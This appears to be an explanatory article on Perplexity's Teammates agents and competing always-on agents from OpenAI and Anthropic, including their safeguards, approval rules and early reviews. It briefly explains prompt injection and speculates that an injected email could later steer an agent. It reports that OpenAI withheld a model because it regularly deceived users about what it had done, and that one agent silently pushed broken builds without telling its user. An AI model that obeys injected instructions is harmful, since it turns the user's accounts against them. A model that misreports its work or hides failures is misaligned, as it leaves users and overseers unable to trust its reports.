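# Perplexity Teammates: AI agents for ongoing projects

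## Perplexity's earlier agents, from the Comet browser to Perplexity Computer

Perplexity, a San Francisco company, launched AI agents called Teammates on November 4, 2026. A user gives a Teammate a role, such as monitoring bug reports or researching a market, and the Teammate plans and carries out the tasks, then returns the result for review (Sugue, *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users*, 2026). Each Teammate has its own thread, desktop and browser, and remembers the context of its project (Kanchwala, *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*, 2026).

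Perplexity had by then been building agents for almost two years, and most of a Teammate's parts come from an earlier product, Perplexity Computer.

### How an AI agent works

A chatbot takes in a message and returns text. If the text is a draft email, the user still has to send it. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to reach a goal, so it can write the email, look up the address and send it. A chatbot and an agent may use the same model but differ in the software around it, which engineers call the harness. An agent's harness gives the model information and turns its output into clicks, commands and messages.

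An agent runs in a loop. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), a study in which one agent operated four different applications by keyboard and mouse, describes the loop in its simplest form. At each step, the model receives the task and all observations and actions so far, in order, ending with the application's current state, and chooses one next action. The software carries out that action and adds a new observation to the history, and the model runs again. In the study, the loop ended when the agent pressed a submit button.

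*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes two ways that a browser's built-in agent can observe a web page. In the first, the harness converts the page into text and numbers every button, link and field. The model then outputs something like "click on element 1582", and the harness performs the click. In the second, the harness passes the model a picture of the page, and the model gives the screen coordinates at which to click or type. Many agents combine the two.

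The history grows with every step, which causes problems on long jobs. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its performance declines well before the window is full. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University said in IBM's *When one AI model isn't enough* that as the input grows, an agent "can start to forget things or fail to execute its task". One remedy is for the agent to start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the job. Each sub-agent begins with a short history that covers only its own part, and several can run at once. Vinitsky said N agents could be N times as fast, provided that the job splits into parallel streams and something coordinates them well. Many jobs can't be split this way because each step needs the result of the one before it.

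Another remedy is memory, which is stored information about the user and past work that the agent can draw on later without carrying all of it in the context window. A plugin (often called a "connector") lets an agent read from or act in an outside service where people keep their work, such as Slack, GitHub or Gmail. A skill is a saved set of instructions for a type of task, such as laying out a slide deck. An automation is a task that runs on a schedule or when something happens, without a new request from the user.

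### From answers to actions: Comet

Perplexity became known for its "answer engine", a search product that answers questions in prose and cites its sources. Its first product that acted for the user was Perplexity Assistant, an agent for Android phones released in January 2025, at almost the same time as OpenAI's agent Operator. Perplexity's agent was free, while Operator cost $200 a month, according to heise online's *Perplexity Assistant*.

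Perplexity took a bigger step in July 2025, when it announced Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), the agent automates research, email sorting and other routine work. An agent inside the browser can work on pages where the user has already logged in, so it doesn't need a separate connection to each service. Perplexity made Comet free for everyone in October 2025. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites earlier research that found people used Comet's agent mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations.

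Comet also set a pattern for how much freedom Perplexity gave its agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of available agents, rated Comet at the top of its autonomy range. Once started, Comet worked on its own, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stopped for approval before sensitive operations. The survey found no agent-specific safety evaluations, outside testing or published benchmark results for Comet. Attacks through instructions hidden on web pages followed, as did a dispute with Amazon.

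Although Comet could act autonomously, it still ran in a browser on the user's device. The next product did its work entirely off the device.

### Perplexity Computer

Perplexity Computer is a cloud service that Perplexity launched on February 25, 2026 for subscribers to Max, its top individual plan. Goldman recalled in *After months of quiet, Perplexity's CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (2026) that chief executive Aravind Srinivas had been oddly quiet for weeks before the launch, while other firms' agents got most of the attention, and that some observers wondered whether the company had lost direction.

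The user describes an end product, such as a website, a report or a dataset, and leaves the method to Computer. A central model breaks the assignment into tasks and subtasks and starts sub-agents to do them. The sub-agents work asynchronously, so none has to wait for another unless it needs its output. In Techzine's example, one sub-agent drafts a document while another collects the data for it. If Computer runs into a problem, it can start more sub-agents to deal with it. At the end, the central model combines the pieces. Perplexity said that a job could run for hours or even months, but nobody outside the company could have checked that claim in launch week.

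The sub-agents used different language models. Computer had 19 models available at launch, and press coverage describes the roles of six. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 handled coding and the core reasoning, which included coordinating the others. Google's Gemini handled deep research, xAI's Grok handled quick, light tasks, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 handled wide searches and tasks that required recalling a long context. Google's Nano Banana made images, and its Veo 3.1 made video. Users could also choose the models for particular subtasks themselves.

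"The orchestration is the product. The model is a tool," Srinivas told Goldman. Perplexity had a commercial reason to say this, because it does not build its own frontier models and has to offer something customers cannot get by paying Anthropic, OpenAI or Google directly. It had some evidence of demand. By its own count, two models handled 90% of its enterprise customers' queries in January 2025, and by December no model handled more than a quarter, as The Next Web reported in *Perplexity turns your Mac mini into a 24/7 AI agent* (2026). Jones, in *Perplexity launches 'Computer' super agent* (2026), saw a danger in models becoming commodities, since nobody needs a service for switching between models that are all alike. One could argue the opposite, that interchangeable models would leave the harness as the only thing worth paying for. Dependence on one supplier looks like the more immediate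 weakness, since a single Anthropic model did the planning for the whole system in February and new Teammates still use a Claude model by default.

Each task runs in an isolated environment with its own file system and browser. *Perplexity Computer Review* (Moore, 2026) describes the environment as a modest Linux machine with two virtual processors, 8 GB of memory, and the usual programming tools installed. It also lists more than 400 connectors to outside services and over 50 skills that the agent loads when a task calls for them.

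#### One job, from request to result

A product manager who writes a newsletter under the name Karo stayed up on launch night to try all this. *Perplexity Computer* (Karo, 2026) describes one job in detail. Karo wanted a small app that would produce callout boxes (the framed notes in an article) in the newsletter's colors and typefaces.

Karo gave Computer a file of brand guidelines, told it to memorize the file for future use, and asked for one sample box. After approving the design, Karo described the desired result, an app that makes boxes in the same style, with a live preview and a button to export the picture. Computer worked out what that required and wrote the app. Karo then asked for a second app, for tables in the same style, and did not need to supply the guidelines again. One further command put both apps into Karo's repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The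 work took less than 30 minutes. Karo's only complaint was that Computer had put a Perplexity watermark on both apps.

Karo does not record which sub-agents did which part, or with which models. Users are more or less meant not to think about such details, and Karo advises readers to tell Computer what they want and leave the "how" to the system. The parallel work is easier to see in the four research reports that Computer produced for Karo the same night. For these, it ran seven kinds of search at once (web, academic, people, image, video, shopping and social), read full pages where many tools read only the search snippets, and compared what the sources said. Karo's experience is close to the best case, because Karo had been a devoted Comet user since its first day and small self-contained apps are easy for any coding agent.

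### The comparison with OpenClaw

Almost everyone who wrote about Computer compared it with OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that had become very popular that winter. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, and users send it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It clears inboxes, manages calendars and checks people in for flights.

In his interview with Goldman, Srinivas contrasted Computer with OpenClaw on where the agent runs and how easy it is to use. OpenClaw typically has broad access to the files, passwords and settings of the machine it is on, and Srinivas likened this to malware because such an agent can so easily damage data or expose secrets. Computer runs in a locked-down cloud environment and never gets control of a personal device. He also said that Perplexity's own engineers had needed a long time to set up OpenClaw, whereas with Computer "even your mom can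 text on the app and delegate tasks".

Both points hold up in part. Moore agreed that Computer removes the setup work of OpenClaw, whose users must write configuration files, manage access keys and keep a machine running. On safety, Srinivas's argument holds for only the first of three dangers that Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect who works on open AI systems, distinguished in the IBM article. An agent can have unrestricted access to the user's own machine, which running it in the cloud prevents. It can also have destructive permissions in the user's accounts, and the cloud does not help with this because an agent allowed to delete emails can wrongly delete them from anywhere. The third danger is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads so that it obeys the attacker. Any agent that reads the open web faces this danger, and Goodhart did not think any of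 these systems were addressing it yet.

Goodhart also attributed the popularity of agents like OpenClaw to a loop that repeats a task, commands that run at set times, and something like a persona for the bot. None of this is advanced technology, but it gave users an agent that kept working and seemed to have a personality. According to IBM, Computer did not appear to replicate that appeal.

### What reviewers found

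Moore's early test is the most useful because Moore spent several days on real projects and described the failures in detail. Moore criticized Computer most harshly as a website builder. Moore's employer, Builder.io, sells an AI tool for building websites, which may have biased that judgment, but the account is specific enough to be worth including.

Moore rated Computer the best ready-made option for research, reports, scheduling, content and data analysis. In one conversation, it could research competitors, turn the findings into slides and email them to a team. It was also very good at compaction, which means summarizing a long history to fit the context window, and it never lost track of the goal during a two-day session.

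Moore had trouble with the connectors, however. The one for Vercel, a web hosting service, lost its authorization after every session, so Moore had to keep logging in again. The one for the marketing tool Ahrefs returned only one kind of data, and Moore had no way to find out why. For GitHub, Moore gave up on the official connector and gave the agent an access key instead. These problems are irritating in a single job, but an agent that is supposed to watch a service for weeks cannot work if its login expires overnight.

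Moore also asked for a basic website, and the agent produced one page in two days. Early on, some software packages failed to install, and the agent did not tell Moore. It kept pushing broken versions of the site to Vercel because it had set up no other way to test its work. This used 10,000 credits, as many as a Max subscription includes in a month. The agent's work improved greatly after Moore read the logs and fixed the installation by hand.

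The agent was still observing and acting in a loop, but its observations did not contain the fact that mattered, so more steps could not help. Niranjan Balasubramanian of Stony Brook University argued in the IBM article that dividing work among agents with separate roles makes errors easier to trace. That may be true for someone who can open the logs, but Moore complained that ordinary users could not see inside the cloud machine. Moore thought a non-programmer would have kept paying with no sign that anything was wrong.

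Computer presumably improved over the year, though there is less evidence for this. In *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027*, written after nine months of daily use, Karo (2026) calls the February model generation "medieval" and jokes about now being annoyed by a job that took all night. But Karo also promises to show readers three places where Computer breaks, and has given up choosing between Perplexity, ChatGPT and Claude and uses all three.

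### Onto the user's own machine

On March 11, 2026, two weeks after Srinivas compared local agents to malware, Perplexity announced a local agent called Personal Computer. It runs continuously on a Mac, ideally a spare Mac mini, and connects the files and apps there to Computer in the cloud. The Next Web listed the precautions meant to set it apart from OpenClaw: the user has to approve sensitive actions, every session leaves a full record, and a kill switch stops the agent at once. The Information reported that Nvidia and the startup Genspark were pitching their own safer versions of OpenClaw that same week.

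Max subscribers got the software on April 16, after a period on a waitlist, according to MacRumors' *Perplexity Launches Personal Computer for Mac* (2026). Perplexity opened it to all users on May 7 through a new Mac app. heise online's *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac now testable* cautioned that most complex tasks would probably still go to Perplexity's servers. The Mac mainly provided its files, its apps and constant availability.

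Personal Computer was always on, so it could watch for triggers in services such as Gmail or Slack and continue work while the user was away. This feature was a precursor to Teammates. At the launch, Srinivas said that an AI operating system takes objectives, rather than instructions as a traditional one does.

Portable Computer, released on August 25, runs a model on the user's own machine. It first ran on Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer, using a version of Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* (2026), the model can nominally take in 256,000 tokens (word fragments) of text, but Perplexity found that it performed poorly beyond 100,000, so the software summarizes anything longer. When a task is too hard for the local model, the agent can use a larger one in the cloud, and it requests permission before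 sending data to outside tools. Work that stays on the machine uses no credits, but the machine costs about $5,000, as Android Authority's *Perplexity launches a local AI agent with zero token costs* (2026) pointed out. A version for Windows PCs with suitable Nvidia graphics cards followed in September. In October, Perplexity added a mode in which Computer works entirely on a Mac, online or offline, which Voorhees covered in *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* (2026).

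### The work that had to be planned in advance

By the autumn of 2026, a user could run Perplexity's agent in the cloud, on a Mac or on an Nvidia desktop. In each case, the agent still worked by assignment. Computer could handle a complex project, but the user had to plan continuing work in advance. For example, Computer could write a good report on a competitor's prices, and an automation could repeat it every Monday, but the user had to foresee the need, choose the schedule and write the instructions. If the competitor then replaced its price list with individual quotes, the automation would keep following the old instructions until someone rewrote them.

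Perplexity's engineers seem to have met this problem first in their own work. *Perplexity is quietly building an AI coding tool* (2026), The Next Web's summary of a Business Insider story, reports that they had been using an internal tool codenamed "Teammate" since May. An internal announcement described its purpose as "owning projects, investigating issues, and monitoring services". A few weeks before the tool went live, the chief technology officer, Denis Yarats, had told engineers that by the end of the year they should "stop looking at code" and simply use AI. The story rested on one unnamed source, and Perplexity declined to comment. Still, the tool was very likely the forerunner of the November product, because the codename and duties match closely. According to Sugue, the public version extends Computer with support for ongoing tasks, larger projects and coordination across several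 agents.

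## OpenAI Dots and Anthropic Claude Duet, September and October 2026

When Perplexity launched Teammates, two larger companies already had agents that kept working between conversations. OpenAI had launched Dots on September 29, 2026, and Anthropic had released Claude Duet on October 21 as a research preview, an early public release that the maker still treats as experimental. Both products manage one person's work as a whole, including email and calendar, whereas each Teammate has a particular role.

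The press presented both as answers to Muse, a personal agent for consumers that Meta had released in the United States on September 8. Keverenge (2026) made the comparison in the headline *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. The Verge used the headline "Anthropic takes on Muse" for a story about Duet, which Owen (2026) cited as a source in *What Claude Duet means for your workday*. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, noted that Muse also runs on a dedicated cloud computer and that, according to Meta, most of what people do with it is free. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company will fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarizes a report in the newsletter Platformer. The comparison was loose that autumn, because Meta's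 plan depends on people buying things, while OpenAI and Anthropic were selling help with office work to subscribers.

### How a dot works

A dot is an always-on agent inside ChatGPT. It appears in the sidebar as a fuzzy, brightly colored character that the user can name. At launch it ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. It has its own cloud computer and browser, so it can keep working after the user closes their laptop, and the user can open that computer at any time to watch the dot work. OpenAI's plugins connect it to more than 4,000 apps, and with permission it can also work directly on the user's laptop.

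OpenAI already offered ChatGPT Work for long jobs that involve tasks across apps and files. A dot can work from a less clearly defined task. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. The user can message or call the dot in ChatGPT, or reach it in Slack or Microsoft Teams. Because the context carries over, someone can start a project in ChatGPT and pass it to colleagues in Slack without explaining it again.

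OpenAI said that when someone reports a bug in its own Slack, the dots start investigating right away. Riley also described an early outside tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot found the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. An ordinary automation would have caught this only if the tester had already set it up to look for missing invoices.

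#### When a dot has to ask

When nobody has given a dot a task, it does what OpenAI calls "proactive research," with read-only access to the user's apps. It could find the unbilled article, but it could not email the publication about it.

A dot working on a task has more freedom, and OpenAI described several checks on it. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that the user chooses which apps to connect and can set Custom Rules for the dot's actions. Any action that could affect the user's accounts or share information must also first pass a separate check called auto-review. The dot asks the user to approve sensitive actions, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the dot if there is a safety concern.

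The read-only rule looks like the strongest of these protections because it does not depend on judging each case correctly. But a prompt injection in an email could presumably still affect the dot later, when it has permission to act, and auto-review and the monitor would then have to catch the result. OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes".

For companies, OpenAI previewed "specialist dots", which are closer to Teammates. An employer sets up each one for a defined job and gives it its own identity and credentials. OpenAI tested these dots internally on procurement and invoice processing. Customers start with small pilots in which OpenAI's engineers help define each agent's responsibilities. Microsoft is working with OpenAI to let companies manage the agents through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for governing agents. According to *Dots are OpenAI's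 new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026), individual users would also soon be able to control several dots.

#### Plans and countries at launch

OpenAI first released Dots to users aged 18 and older on ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium. Pro had three tiers, Pro 100, Pro 200 and Pro 500, and the last two cost $200 and $500 a month. Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) did not get access. Enterprise customers could use a beta version, which was off by default.

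For the first month, work done by dots did not count toward a plan's usage allowance, and OpenAI said it would announce terms afterwards. Subscribers therefore could not know in September how much keeping a dot would cost. This matters more for an always-on agent than for a chatbot, because the agent can use up an allowance while its owner is doing something else.

### The model OpenAI withheld

On September 28, the day before the Dots launch, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other executives made a point the next day of reassuring users that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra. They described the older model as much better aligned, which roughly means that it does what its users and developers intend. OpenAI did release a cheaper model from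 the newer generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, on launch day for ChatGPT Work and its coding agent Codex.

Deception of this kind would do more harm in a dot than in a chatbot. People who ask a chatbot for a draft can read the draft. A dot works mostly out of sight, and although its owner can open its computer and check, people use dots so that they don't have to do that all day. If the forgetful tester's dot had falsely reported sending the invoice, he might have found out only when no money arrived. Approval requests would not have helped, because they cover only what an agent is about to do.

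The evidence for the older model comes from OpenAI's own testing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it published an evaluation in which the model produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Additional confirmation and automated review improved the result further, which is some support for the checks OpenAI put around Dots. The differences are large, but users can't tell from a relative reduction how often things go wrong, and a model can avoid unintended outcomes and still misreport its work. OpenAI also had a strong interest in presenting the model behind Dots as the safe choice, because it had repeatedly disclosed cases of its agents misbehaving in tests.

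### Two early tests

Casey Newton of Platformer used his dot, a blue cloud named Kicker, for small-business paperwork. Kicker declined a radio show's request because it conflicted with Newton's schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer about a new vacation policy, and answered a bookkeeper's questions. Its most involved job was helping to fill out a document for an insurance broker, for which it found the lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents.

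Earlier in the summer, Newton had experimented with Town, an agent that users direct by messaging an avatar. After limited testing of OpenAI's Dots, he wrote that it impressed him most and that he found it highly capable, intuitive and focused on actual work. The insurance document is the best evidence for this, because no single app held the answers. The dot had to work out where each one might be and combine private files with public information. The Platformer report also warned that an agent requires a massive amount of trust, because access to someone's messages, email and banking information can go wrong in many ways.

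Dan Shipper of Every, a publication that reviews AI products, had more difficulty. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes his several days with a dot called Boo, which read his email, used Slack and ran other ChatGPT threads for him. Boo sorted incoming requests so he could handle them without opening his inbox. While he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time would clash with an unread meeting request in Slack.

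Even so, Shipper thought the product too buggy to recommend. He had frequent trouble with permissions, messages got lost, and Boo often could not connect to the browser inside the ChatGPT app. A more basic problem was that neither Shipper nor Boo was always clear about whether Boo should work on its own computer, in the app's browser, or through a separate ChatGPT thread that it had started. Dots were also slow to edit Google documents through their browser. ChatGPT's new document editor, which OpenAI launched the same day, did not have that lag.

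Shipper advised most people to wait a week or two for OpenAI to fix the worst problems. He saw little reason for committed users of Muse or similar agents to switch, unless they also used ChatGPT or Codex heavily. He nevertheless came to use Boo instead of starting new Codex threads, and it became the main way he used ChatGPT.

Most of Shipper's complaints were about connections and the interface, much like Moore's trouble with the connectors in Perplexity Computer. OpenAI can fix such faults with updates. The lost messages are still worrying, because a user who hears nothing from an agent will tend to assume that nothing needs attention. Both trials were also short. Newton and Shipper could find out in a few days whether a dot was useful, but not how it would handle a responsibility over several months, when its instructions are out of date and its owner has stopped checking.

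### Dots from October to December

On October 28, OpenAI began letting Pro users in the United States text their dots through iMessage or RCS, the messaging standard on Android phones. A dot can also text first when it has a relevant update. OpenAI lets a dot exchange texts only with its owner, which keeps strangers from giving it orders by text. The feature does not give the dot or OpenAI access to the user's other text conversations. Another company, Linq, carries the messages, and OpenAI said that it and outside security firms had tested the arrangement extensively for weaknesses.

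The larger change came on December 2, when OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots were coming to ChatGPT Plus worldwide. Plus costs $20 a month (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan*), a tenth of the price of Perplexity's Max plan. OpenAI also extended dots to the Business Standard plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. The rollout is gradual, and Plus subscribers pay nothing extra, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026). The Free and Go plans do not include a dot. Users who have a dot can pause it.

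*OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) notes that with this, OpenAI reached European consumers before Meta or Anthropic did. For Enterprise customers, OpenAI reversed its September setting and turned dots on by default. These customers pay no additional charge until January 14, 2027, when billing starts.

oaoage's *dots* (2026) lists several new abilities that came with the December update. A dot can now log in to websites, with the user's approval, using credentials stored in 1Password or in ChatGPT's own password manager. Plus and Pro users in the United States can let it buy things through ChatGPT Wallet, and they have to approve every purchase separately. Users can also call their dots from Apple CarPlay, while texting remains limited to eligible Pro subscribers.

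A new overview screen lists what the dot is watching and working on, so the user can check results and delete tasks. That should help with part of Shipper's confusion, and it lets the user find responsibilities the dot still has that the user no longer needs.

The Plus, Pro and Business plans include dots with temporarily higher usage limits, but work started in Codex or ChatGPT Work counts toward the plan's allowance at the normal rate. Shipper's dot spent much of its time running other ChatGPT threads, so the plan's allowance may matter more to heavy users than the dot's own. OpenAI had already doubled the Work and Codex allowance on Pro 100 and Pro 500 in late October, and it did the same for Pro 200 subscribers on the lower of that tier's two allowances.

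OpenAI's examples had also changed since September, when they were mostly about bugs and invoices. In December, OpenAI described a dot that catches an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal, and another that watches for apartments. A third finds that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. These examples are much closer to Muse. They also fit Altman's comment to reporters in September that they should expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday".

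The timing calls for some caution, because OpenAI let dots log in and spend money in the same update that brought them to a far larger and probably less technical group of users. Users must approve each purchase, which limits the damage from any one mistake if they read the requests, but someone who has approved 40 sensible purchases may not read the next request carefully.

### Claude Duet

Anthropic designed Claude Duet for professionals and small-business owners. It is available as a separate app for iOS and Android and on the claude.ai website. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an agent that brings users whatever needs their attention, keeps working while they are away and checks with them before acting on their behalf. Duet uses Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier.

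Like Perplexity, Anthropic already had most of the features it needed. Anthropic's *Release notes* show that it added scheduled tasks to Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, on February 25, 2026, the same day that Perplexity launched Computer. In March, Anthropic gave Cowork a persistent thread that users could reach from their phones. In July, it began running Cowork sessions remotely, so that they continued after the user closed the laptop and scheduled tasks could run with no device online. Duet combines these features and adds the ongoing task of watching the user's apps.

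The user messages Duet by text or voice in a single running thread. The user's existing Claude memory, skills and apps are available from the first message. Duet works with more than 6,000 connectors and plugins. Each morning it sends a short brief on the most important items across the connected apps, and during the day it is supposed to write only when something needs the user's attention. It also takes on assigned tasks, from scheduling a meeting to building a sales forecast or a web app, and returns finished documents, spreadsheets and slides for review.

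#### A morning with Duet, as Anthropic presents it

Anthropic's *Claude Duet* product page illustrates this with a growing café business. The owner's morning brief has five items: a job candidate whose other offer expires at 6 p.m., a customer's requested changes to a $410,000 renewal, a health permit needed for a new café in Chicago, a meeting with investors on Thursday, and 27 delivery orders that went wrong over the weekend. Duet has already drafted refunds for the orders and summarized the customer's changes.

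For the Chicago café, Duet has built a 41-item checklist from the owner's last two openings. It reports that 33 items are done or on track, that it is watching seven, and that one, the $640 health permit fee, needs the owner today. Duet has filled in the county's form and presents a payment request that expires in eight minutes. The owner approves it, and Duet pays. It then says it has asked the county for an inspection on November 6 or 7.

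Later, the owner asks Duet to fix a crowded slide in the investor presentation, and Duet splits it into two. When the owner tells it to send the presentation to an investor, Duet writes the email and asks again before sending it from the owner's account.

The example is marketing, so everything in it goes well, but it shows how Duet does the preparation and leaves the owner with decisions that take a few seconds each. The owner approves the payment and is asked about the investor email, but the example shows no approval for the message to the county. Perhaps the permit approval was meant to cover it, or perhaps Duet treats a request for a date as too minor to ask about. Users will want to know which actions Duet takes without asking, since a message to a government office is also an action on their behalf.

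#### Approval and safeguards

Duet asks for approval before big steps such as sending a payment or deleting something, and Owen considered this rule its main safeguard. Anthropic also runs Duet's actions through a classifier, a model that sorts them into those to allow and those to stop. It already used this classifier in Claude Code, its coding agent, to block steps that the user did not ask for. This automatic check lets small actions go ahead without interrupting the user.

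Anthropic added another classifier and accompanying instructions to check each message for leaks of sensitive information, reasoning that an agent that reads email and sends messages constantly decides where information should go. Duet also never directly sees the user's passwords or sign-in tokens, so an attacker who tricked the model could not simply get it to repeat them. Anthropic had its own red teams (staff who play attackers) and an outside firm try to break in, and it pays members of the public who report security flaws. The list of safeguards in its launch announcement does not include the rate at which attacks still succeeded, which would be more useful to a prospective user than the list itself.

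#### Access, cost and the interval between checks

Only Pro and Max subscribers in the United States could join the Duet waitlist. Anthropic sent invitations in waves and left out Team and Enterprise accounts for the time being, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026). Duet costs nothing beyond the subscription, but it shares usage limits with the rest of Claude.

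Duet also checks for new developments only every few hours, so it is less continuous than some descriptions suggest. The Stochastic Parrot's *Every's "Always-on" Claude Duet Label Meets a Metered Every-Few-Hours Interval* (2026), a machine-run comparison of press coverage, contrasted this interval with the term "always-on." Between checks, Duet can still work on a task the user has assigned. The interval saves usage, since an agent has to run its model every time it looks through someone's apps. But an email that arrives just after one check may have to wait for the next, which could matter a great deal for the job candidate whose other offer expires at 6 p.m., though not for a café opening in 26 days.

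### Duet's weaknesses and the lack of outside tests

Anthropic was fairly open about Duet's limitations. Dotson (2026), in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals*, reported that Duet might misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent. It gives less priority to personal errands, such as booking tickets, because Anthropic designed it around work. Unlike a dot, it also cannot show users its browser, so they cannot directly watch it use a website.

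The trouble with urgency is the most serious of these, because sorting what matters from what can wait is most of what Duet is for. Users will notice if Duet interrupts them too often and can correct it, but if it doesn't tell them about something important, they may find out too late or never. For the same reason, any feedback that Anthropic collects will underreport these omissions. Owen advised people who get access to start with low-stakes tasks and keep checking how Duet sorts things. This is sensible, but users who have to reread their whole inbox won't save much time.

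Independent tests of Duet are scarce, probably in part because of the waitlist. The accounts of daily use in the launch coverage came from Anthropic staff. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team talks through his to-do list with Duet on walks. Karan Ahuja, who leads the Duet team, uses it to schedule user interviews and ship code. They presumably find it useful, but they know its limits far better than a café owner would, and they can fix it when it fails.

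Duet seems to have changed little in the weeks after its launch. Anthropic's release notes listed no update to it through early November, and on December 3 Faisal reported that it had still not reached consumers in Europe.

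## The launch in November 2026: access, price and rollout

Perplexity announced Teammates on November 4, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic opened its preview of Duet. Taiwan's TechNews dated the launch to November 5, according to AiSeek's *Perplexity's Teammates brings persistent work agents to its $200-a-month Max plan* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage. The time difference with California probably explains the later date. Most press coverage that week repeated the company's description, since few people could have used a Teammate for more than a day or two.

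### The jobs Perplexity proposed

Perplexity suggested that a Teammate could run ad campaigns, do legal research or act as an on-call engineer, who responds when a company's software breaks. Kanchwala wrote that, as an on-call engineer, it would investigate alerts and open requests for fixes. The documentation that Sugue summarized also lists competitive research, tracing a fault across GitHub, Linear (a task tracker) and Datadog (a monitoring service), and software optimization, in which a Teammate tries several approaches in parallel and reports the measured results. By mid-November, Perplexity was also proposing quality assurance and customer service.

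These jobs differ in how soon somebody would notice a mistake. If a Teammate reports that it has made a program faster, an engineer can time the program. A request for a fix has no effect until someone accepts it. But an ad campaign spends money from the moment it starts, and a wrong legal citation looks like a correct one until a reader looks it up.

Srinivas predicted on X that organizations would eventually have hundreds of Teammates working for each person. Punto Informatico's *Perplexity lancia i Teammates* described this as more like a small army than an office, and raised the questions of who would give the orders, check the work and take responsibility when something went wrong.

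The checking alone would be hard. If an employee had 100 Teammates and each asked one question a day that took five minutes to answer, the employee would spend more than eight hours a day answering them. Teammates can supervise one another and bring in more agents when the workload grows, according to Begeek's *Perplexity veut vous offrir une équipe de collaborateurs IA avec « Teammates »* (2026). This is a partial solution, because one person might then deal with only a few of them directly and get fewer questions. But that person would know about most of the work only through agents' reports on other agents.

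### Who could use Teammates

Perplexity released Teammates as a research preview on the web, only for individual Max subscribers, so Pro subscribers had no access. Enterprise Pro and Enterprise Max did not include Teammates by default, and it is unclear whether a company could get access by asking.

Perplexity put Teammates on a consumer plan, which fits poorly with the proposed jobs, because on-call engineering and customer service mostly happen inside companies. Perplexity's help page on Max recommends Enterprise Max to business users, partly for its data security. In November, an engineer who wanted a Teammate to watch an employer's alerts would have had to connect the employer's GitHub and Slack to a personal subscription, which many employers would not allow.

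The table below lists the plans. The credit figures come from Perplexity's help pages from late August and early September, two months before the launch. The Pro and Enterprise Pro prices come from Karo's June 2026 price comparison, and the Enterprise Max price comes from Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork*.

| Plan | Price | Monthly credits | Teammates at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 a month | None | No |
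| Max | $200 a month or $2,000 a year | 10,000 | Yes |
| Enterprise Pro | About $40 a seat | 500 | Not by default |
| Enterprise Max | $325 a seat | 15,000 | Not by default |

Perplexity has opened Max-only products to other subscribers within weeks. Computer started on Max in February, and Pro subscribers had it 16 days later, by March 13. Personal Computer took three weeks to go from Max to everyone. At that pace, Teammates would have reached Pro before the end of November.

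That does not seem to have happened by early December for Pro or the enterprise plans. The last access change the press covered appears to be the Mac release in mid-November, though a change for some business customers might have gone unreported. Cost may be part of the reason. Pro subscribers get no monthly credits, so after the one-time bonus of 4,000 ran out, their Teammates would stop unless they kept buying credits.

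### From the web to the iPhone and the Mac

At launch, Perplexity promised mobile and desktop versions, and Kanchwala wrote on November 6 that both were still coming. Reports differ on when the iPhone version arrived. On November 7, Begeek listed the web and iOS as available, but Levytam (2026), in *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates' AI Agents for Ongoing Projects*, still described iOS as "coming soon" on November 13. IT之家 (IT Home), in *实现“躺平式办公”* (2026), reported on November 14 that Max subscribers could now use Teammates in Perplexity's Mac app, and that the feature had previously worked only on the web and iOS.

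The last two reports were published less than two and a half hours apart. Levytam's article appeared just before midnight UTC on November 13, and IT之家's appeared at 10:23 a.m. Beijing time on November 14. Perplexity could hardly have released the iOS version and then the Mac version in that time, and Begeek had already reported the iOS version a week earlier. Levytam was most likely repeating the wording from launch day.

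Teammates therefore probably launched on the web on November 4, on iOS by November 7, and in the Mac app on November 13 San Francisco time (November 14 in Beijing). None of these reports mentions Teammates on Android or Windows, although Computer itself runs on Android.

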